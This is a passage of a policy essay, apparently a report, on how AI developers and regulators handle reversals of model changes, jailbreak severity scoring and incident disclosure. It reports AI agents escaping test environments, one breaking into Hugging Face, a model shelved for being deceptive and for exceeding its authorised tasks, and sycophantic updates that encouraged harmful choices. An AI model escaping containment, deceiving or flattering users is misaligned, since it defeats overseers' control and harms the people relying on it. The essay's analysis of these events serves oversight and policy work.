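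With the change, the classifier flags more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. If the share of false positives rose by one percentage point, someone who sends 200 harmless requests a day would get two extra blocks. As with the biology filter in August, outsiders learned about the improvement but couldn't measure its downside.

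### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get its level. They can raise the level if they think it is too low, but they can't lower it. If the first axis scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

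| Axis | What it measures | The bypass Amazon reported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Probably above zero, since it exposed several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Possibly high, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple |
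| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Uncertain: the report was private, but others might find a simple technique themselves |

Anthropic's evidence puts the reported bypass at CJS-0, regardless of its scores on the other three axes. An official who believed the technique could expose Mythos's hacking abilities would score it much higher on the first axis and reach a different result. The scale would not have ended the June dispute, but it would have focused the dispute on a question both sides could test, which the 90-minute phone deadline did not do.

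If a jailbreak is scored by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, its score can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single decision, since blocking a model from finding what everyone can find protects nobody. But if all developers measure themselves against one another, the first to release a strong model with weak safeguards lowers everyone else's scores, and nobody can undo this if that model's weights are public.

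The scale is incomplete as a trigger metric. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. But it has not said what score should lead it to suspend a model, what score would justify a government order, or who settles disagreements about scores. The rule against lowering a result protects well against a company playing down a problem, but a company that scores its own jailbreaks can still score them zero on the first axis.

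Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposed scale with CVSS, the scoring system that security teams have used for software flaws for about two decades. Anthropic's scale is far less established. The company still called it an early draft in late November 2026, and there is no sign that the government or another developer has formally adopted it.

### What customers lost

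Customers had no useful warning, because the cutoff came on a Friday evening, less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had promised to keep each model version unchanged, but that did not help customers once it had to switch the model off.

Developers could still send all their requests to Opus 4.8, which was already handling Fable 5's flagged requests, if they accepted weaker answers. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, so few companies had had time to rebuild their products around it, and the same order six months later could have done far more damage.

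Losing access was more serious for some Mythos 5 users, because they were using it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Foreign organisations waited longest to get it back. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and was still negotiating access for its international partners.

Fable 5's return was gradual too. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half their weekly usage allowance on it until July 7, and after that they needed credits. Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer than those who bought it directly.

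After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of a model's users. Without them, a company with engineers in several countries might have to cut off all of them, as Anthropic did. Opus 4.8 was an adequate fallback only because it was not one of the two models Lutnick had named. A customer who wants protection against an order covering everything Anthropic sells needs a second supplier.

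## Who inside a company can order a reversal

Most reversals are a company's own decision, although Anthropic had no choice about suspending Fable 5. Companies rarely name the person who decided. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that assign some decisions to particular people or bodies, but these frameworks are mainly about whether a new model could cause a catastrophe, so they don't apply well to most reversals.

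### Who decides on paper

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Not named |
| Decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Can overrule | The board | No general power stated, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports | Not stated |
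| Must be told | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Trust, after the decision | Governments, in some cases |
| Models already in use | Covered if a change might make the model much more dangerous, or if safeguards seem to be failing | Covered by reports every three to six months | Covered by monitoring and reviews after release |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews a model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive can reject the recommendation or decide without hearing from the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and members for one-year terms that it can renew. A member who objects too often could therefore lose the seat, though there is no public sign that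 this has happened.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. In October 2025, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that strengthened the committee's powers. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the framework would allow the release. This power could presumably extend to withdrawing a model already in use, but the example in the agreements is halting a release. On safety questions, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

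Anthropic gives the decision to two people. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. Read literally, this requires both to agree, which would give the officer a veto. The policy has no rule for a deadlock.

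They must then promptly send their decision and the staff's criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

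In July, Anthropic stopped promising the full Risk Reports to everyone with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted version. It is reasonable for a fast-growing company to limit who sees its most sensitive information, but this also means fewer people can notice when a decision rests on a bad argument.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is much less specific, referring to an "appropriate governance function" without naming the people in it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google presumably has answers to both, but an outsider can't tell whether, for example, the executive responsible for a product also helps decide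 whether it is safe. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not dealt with.

### Rules for releases, applied to models in use

OpenAI published its framework on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The framework would not have stopped that update because it applies to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers an update only if the model might plausibly reach a new level of dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The April update made GPT-4o more flattering, and nobody has suggested that it improved the model's abilities in biology. In the April 15 revision, OpenAI also moved the risk of AI persuading people from the framework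 to the Model Spec and other policies.

The other two frameworks have much the same gap. Google fully reassesses a new version of a model only if it is meaningfully more capable and the company thinks this could undermine its earlier case for safety. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between its regular reports when it deploys a significantly more capable model. A change that makes a model behave worse without changing its abilities could fail to trigger any of the three rules, and that is roughly what happened with GPT-4o and Grok.

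The frameworks contain some provisions for models already in use. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. In an emergency it can ask the Safety Advisory Group for a fast-track review, while the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leaders. This would work better if the chair and the leaders had practised, but OpenAI also announced in the 2025 framework that it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards. Those attacks can show that a filter is weak, but they don't test whether anyone can reach the chief executive outside working hours.

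OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, comes closer to a rule for reversals. It sets a lower threshold for severe harm, with examples starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and it explicitly covers deployed models. OpenAI may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate and, if necessary, contain it. OpenAI does not specify who on those teams may withdraw a model, or whether an executive has to agree first.

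When OpenAI approves a model under this framework, it records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for safety. These conditions could serve as triggers for a reversal, written before anyone has a product to defend. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing its most serious risks, so both frameworks apply.

Anthropic has the clearest rule about loosening a safeguard. Once it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. This rule is meant for changes like the narrowing of Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. But Anthropic can make such a change and report it months later. The policy also has no threshold for hacking, so it would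 have been little help in deciding how to respond to the cybersecurity bypass in June.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three companies allow themselves to lower their protections in some cases because of what other developers do. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model with dangerous capabilities of that type and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the reduction "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that last claim.

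OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. This makes some sense, because if anyone can get instructions for a dangerous experiment from a rival's model, blocking biologists on ChatGPT frustrates them and barely slows an attacker.

But several companies can reason this way at once. Suppose a careless rival creates 100 units of risk, and five other companies each add 1 unit with strong safeguards or 5 with weaker ones. If one of the five weakens its safeguards, the total rises from 105 to 109, an increase of about 4% that the company could honestly call not meaningful. If all five do it, the total rises to 125, an increase of 19%. Each of them is still far more protective than the careless rival, so OpenAI's last condition would not prevent this.

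The decision follows OpenAI's usual procedure, so the chief executive can make it without the board's prior approval. OpenAI does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model.

Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's revised framework and its attention to newer threats, while others were worried. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It can now release a model with dangerous abilities if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, so the quality of that judgement matters more than before.

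Google's version has fewer conditions than OpenAI's. When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider whether a similarly capable public model has weak protections, because releasing its own model would then add less risk. Google does not promise to announce that it has relied on this argument.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that language. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

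Its main reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself that a model had not quite crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

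*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, sets out objections to the rewrite and then partly defends it. One objection is that a pause would have been a credible warning that the risks were serious, and breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies deploying the model anyway will not get the same reaction. Another is that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. A third is that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

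However, the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second, in 2024, broadened this to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not honor, and noted that it had not lowered any protection already in place.

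That is a fair defence of the new wording, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for letting people believe the old wording was binding. Anthropic employees who wanted to hold back or withdraw a model could also point to the old wording, but now they have to win the argument on the merits.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it clearly leads everyone else in building extremely capable models. The other is when there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which seems the most likely situation. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, a freedom any company already has.

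Anthropic's new policy is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Williams and Freund would have liked Anthropic to go further, for instance by requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

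### The holds of August and September 2026

On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and halted any work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Over the previous three weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments at least three times and had once broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

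OpenAI may not have followed its own 2025 framework, which requires it to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused only some of the work. OpenAI could argue that it had not confirmed Astra was at that level, or that the new controls were the required safeguards. The first argument is a little hard to reconcile with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Still, the 2025 framework visibly affected what the company did, and outsiders could compare the company's actions with its rules.

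*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The framework has rules for individual models but none for slowing frontier training in general, so the company's leaders presumably made this decision using their own judgement.

In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model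 was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is the best public evidence so far that OpenAI has kept its May 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. The situation that led to the promise was somewhat different. In April 2025 OpenAI overruled uneasy testers, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed formal tests, and it is much easier to stop a launch over a measured failure.

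Both decisions were also easier than a reversal because the public wasn't using either model. Shelving an unreleased model loses the company money and perhaps its lead, but it doesn't break customers' software or take away anyone's companion. Users were already attached to GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI brought it back despite its sycophancy. The 2026 holds show that OpenAI will delay a model it considers unsafe, but they are weak evidence that it would withdraw a popular one.

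### Speed, knowledge and conflicts of interest

The engineers on call are the obvious people to order an urgent reversal because they are available, can see the system, and know how to undo the latest change. But they may not know why the company made the change or who relies on it, so they will sometimes revert something that was fine. Board members are further from the daily pressure to ship, but they may need days to meet, and they rely mostly on what executives tell them.

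How much it matters who decides depends on how fast the harm accumulates. Suppose half of all alarms are real, and mistakenly reverting a sound change does 20 units of harm. Engineers act within an hour and revert 30% of the sound changes that set off an alarm. A safety group takes two days and reverts 10% of them, and a board takes ten days and reverts 5%. All three eventually revert every harmful change.

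| Expected loss per alarm | Real harm of 10 units a day | Real harm of 0.5 units a day |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineers | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Safety group | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Board | 50.5 | 3.0 |

With these invented numbers, the engineers should decide if the harm is above about 2 units a day, the safety group if it is between 0.125 and about 2, and the board only if it is below 0.125. A company can also let engineers revert at once and have the safety group review the decision within a couple of days, so most of the engineers' mistakes would be short-lived.

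Engineers should not be able to loosen a safeguard on their own. They see the complaints about blocked requests, but not the harm that the filter prevents. One person acting alone can also do a lot of damage, as xAI found in May 2025 when someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. Requiring a second approval from someone who doesn't answer to the head of the product is a small burden compared with the damage it could prevent.

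Product heads know best what users depend on, so they should help decide how to make a change, including how much notice to give. Luka needed someone who understood how users would react before it removed erotic role-play from Replika. But product heads are badly placed to decide whether a popular feature is too dangerous to keep, because withdrawing a feature that brings people back can make it harder to meet a target for daily users, such as the one OpenAI had in October 2025.

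A separate safety body has more expertise than the board and less interest in growth than the product team. But it may keep filters too strict for too long, because people will blame it for a disaster and hardly ever for a thousand biology students who could not get an answer. Its independence also depends on who appoints it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could give frank advice to a chief executive who wants to hear it, but if the chief executive doesn't, the group's main protection is that the board might step in.

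The board is therefore most useful for slower decisions, such as whether to weaken a safeguard permanently because a rival has none. Those decisions can usually wait a week, and the executives who propose them have the most to gain. Anthropic's requirement for approval by the board and the Trust suits such decisions well. The board should decide in advance who may act without its approval in an emergency.

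### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders watch some of this from inside. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports themselves. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

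OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Neither company has given the evaluators a veto over releases or reversals.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to make changes, while METR can only publish its findings. Publication can be enough, as when one paragraph in a system card led Anthropic to abandon Fable 5's hidden limit within two days. But a report that takes weeks to appear would have come too late for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was in use for about five days.

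Evaluators will probably be more useful for changes that users can't see. With employee-level access, METR might be able to find out how often Fable 5's narrower biology filter misses dangerous requests, a figure that Anthropic left out in August.

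## What the law requires to be disclosed and what regulators can order

Much of AI law requires companies to tell officials about serious harm and some changes in risk, but the public learns little of what they report. For example, the European Commission could demand the miss rate of Fable 5's biology filter, which Anthropic has not published, but it would generally have to keep the answer confidential. None of the three main laws on advanced models, in the EU, California and New York, requires a company to announce that it has reversed a safeguard.

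### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable and widely used enough to harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

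Article 55 fits on a page, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The European Commission does not treat following the Code as conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law, but a company that has not signed must show another adequate way of complying.

Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report before launching a model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It also describes the safeguards and includes the system prompt, so the AI Office gets the prompt even if the company never publishes it.

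The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's behaviour. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing it. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, though the Office can allow more time. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

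A change to a filter can also trigger these rules, because the Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. But the company judges whether the change is big enough to trigger them. If Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its narrower biology filter was as safe as the old one, it did not have to update the report before releasing the new filter.

The Code also requires a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks are no longer acceptable or soon won't be, and to assess the model again before going ahead. This is stricter than anything in the American laws, although the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable. A company can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or products. That would reduce the conflict of interest when a product head judges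 a popular feature.

Safeguards that block too much get far less attention. The Code's introduction encourages companies to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but the Code sets no limit on false positives and no deadline for fixing them.

### Reporting serious incidents in Europe

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) sets out what counts as a serious incident. A model must have malfunctioned or been involved in an event that led, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms. The list includes death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets these deadlines:

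| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, whom it hurt and what the company has done about it, but the root cause analysis can come later. A company can therefore roll back a model before it understands the fault, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and still report on time. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

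The Code doesn't require a separate report on a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The company may still have to update its Model Report because of a near miss, and when it reports an incident, it must mention any related pattern of near misses.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request documents under Article 91. Article 92 allows it to test a model, appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Article 93 allows it to request that a company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

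Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is the harsher step, and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A company would probably argue in court that the Commission can't call a withdrawal necessary without testing the model.

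The procedure is deliberately slow. The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice", and before imposing a fine it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. This gives companies some protection from a shutdown like the one the US government imposed on Fable 5 within hours, but it also means the Commission would almost certainly act too late to stop a bad update that lasts five days. These articles also give the Commission no obvious way to make a company restore a retired model or loosen an excessive filter.

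The Commission's first big test concerns the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

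On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had sent the first requests about eight weeks earlier.

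The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, and several lawyers think this means the Commission has no authority over the tests. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its use. Much may depend on whether each model was already on the market when it escaped. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have little say over decisions about unreleased models, such as OpenAI's partial halt to work on Astra in August.

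### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will take effect on January 1, 2027. A March 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

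SB 53 is most useful to the public when a company rewrites its safety framework. A large developer must publish the framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. It must also give its reasons for the change. New York will require the same, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

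The 30-day rule applies to the framework that a company publishes to comply with the law, which may leave a loophole. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose but still has the older *Preparedness Framework*. It could argue that the rule does not cover changes to the older document.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company can put this information in a system card (Goodwin, 2025). A company could reasonably decide that changing a filter or a system prompt does not make the model "substantially modified".

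Both states require companies to report "critical safety incidents", a much narrower category than Europe's serious incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

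A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

In California the company has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both laws require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that a company in New York can amend its report as it learns more, which makes the short deadline easier to meet.

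The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share the reports with the governor, lawmakers and the federal government. From 2027, they must publish an annual summary of the reports that doesn't identify companies. Normally every three months, large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

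SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A company may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. These protections would probably not have helped the OpenAI staff who set up a Slack channel about sycophancy in April 2025, because sycophancy is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

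Neither state law lets officials order a company to withdraw a model. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risks or about whether the company follows its framework. States can use other laws against more ordinary harm, as Virginia and Oregon are doing over Grok's images.

The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws but has not yet replaced these two. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court.

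Congress could override state AI laws, and members have drafted bills that would. A House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), giving the government a more suitable tool than the export controls it used on Fable 5. Neither draft has become law. Smith expects the mix of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though the new Congress might agree on a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

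### Who has to be told about a reversal

The table shows how these rules apply to four kinds of change at a company that has signed the EU's Code and is large enough for the state laws to apply in full. The duties under New York's law begin on January 1, 2027.

| Event | EU AI Office | State officials | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful update withdrawn | Within 2 to 15 days if it contributed to a serious incident. Otherwise an updated Model Report, if the case for safety no longer holds | Only for a critical safety incident: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty to announce it |
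| Classifier loosened | Updated Model Report, finished before release, if the change materially weakens the case for safety. Otherwise in the next regular update, if one is due | No separate notice | Only if the company considers the model substantially modified, in a transparency report at release |
| Hidden limit added | In the Model Report at launch or in a later update, if the limit is a safeguard against systemic risk | No separate notice | Uncertain, because the company may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard |
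| Framework weakened | Full text within five business days of approval, with reasons | No separate notice | Within 30 days, with reasons |

A company must publicly explain a rewrite of its framework even if no user notices any difference, but it may not have to say anything when it withdraws a model after millions of people have noticed a fault.

The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it lets them remove details to keep a safeguard effective. Anthropic could have used its argument about probing to leave Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research out of a public summary. The law may therefore not have required the system card paragraph that caused the backlash.

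### An update like the one of April 2025

Suppose a company updates its chatbot on January 4, 2027, when all three laws apply. The update makes the chatbot flatter users and encourage their delusions. The A/B test had looked good, though a few testers had felt uneasy. Users complain, and the company restores the previous version on January 9.

Before the release, the company would have had to send the AI Office a new assessment only if it had reason to believe that the update undermined its case for safety. It could say that its tests had given it no such reason. This might be different if it had already listed harm to users' mental health as a systemic risk. The Code includes "public mental health" among the examples that companies must consider, so a company that took this seriously would have a test for it and a result to report. The Code's more specific category of "harmful manipulation"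 fits less well, because it concerns strategic attempts to distort people's beliefs or behaviour, and the model's flattery was unintended.

On January 20, a doctor in Lyon writes to the company. A patient with bipolar disorder stopped taking medication after the chatbot praised the idea, and is now in hospital.

| What the company knows | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Users find the chatbot flattering | Not reportable | Not reportable |
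| A patient is in hospital, and the chatbot probably contributed | Report by February 4 | Probably not reportable |
| The patient has died | Report by January 30 | Probably not reportable |
| Sixty users have died after separate conversations | Report within 10 days of learning of the first | Probably not reportable |

The surprising result in the last row follows from the definitions. Sixty deaths after separate conversations are hard to describe as a single incident, and bad medical encouragement is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The company could also argue that it never lost control of the model, because the model behaved as it was trained to. A state might argue otherwise. The 24-hour rule would not help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

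Even in Europe, the company would report the patient's case confidentially, nearly four weeks after withdrawing the update. In 2025, OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the rollback, though none of these laws would have required it to publish either one.

### Should companies have to disclose more?

The best argument for a public notice is that confidential reporting depends on it. The company in the example learned of the harm only because the doctor wrote to it. A doctor who has never heard of a faulty update has little reason to connect it with a patient's relapse, and a family looking through old chats can't tell whether the model was behaving normally that week. The Code requires companies to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents, but these people first need to know that something went wrong. Researchers also need to know when a change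 was made so they can compare what happened before and after it.

A notice would also let people check how a company applies the thresholds. The company decides whether an update undermined its case for safety, and nobody outside it can challenge that decision without knowing about the update.

But disclosure can help attackers. If a company announces that it has withdrawn a classifier because a certain disguise got past it, someone may try the same disguise on a rival's model. This is a good reason to keep the technique secret for a while, but a much weaker reason to hide the date, the kind of fault and the number of users affected. An update that made a model flatter its users involves no such secret. Under the Code, a company can delay publishing an independent evaluator's findings by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing them would materially increase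 the risk. Lawmakers could apply the same limit to the company's own notices.

A second objection is that companies will hesitate to reverse a change if doing so creates paperwork, bad publicity and evidence for lawsuits. To reassure them, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says this may not hold in practice. A public notice would be even easier for plaintiffs to use, and Virginia is already quoting xAI's published prompts against the company.

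How much a duty discourages reversals depends on what sets it off. Suppose that leaving a fault in place will cost a company 10 units, switching back costs 8, and publishing a notice costs 3. If only a reversal requires a notice, reverting costs 11 and the company will leave the fault alone. If the faulty update itself requires a notice, leaving it in place costs 13 and the company will revert. This assumes that someone will discover the fault. With a probability q of discovery, the company reverts if

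8 + 3 < 10 + 3q

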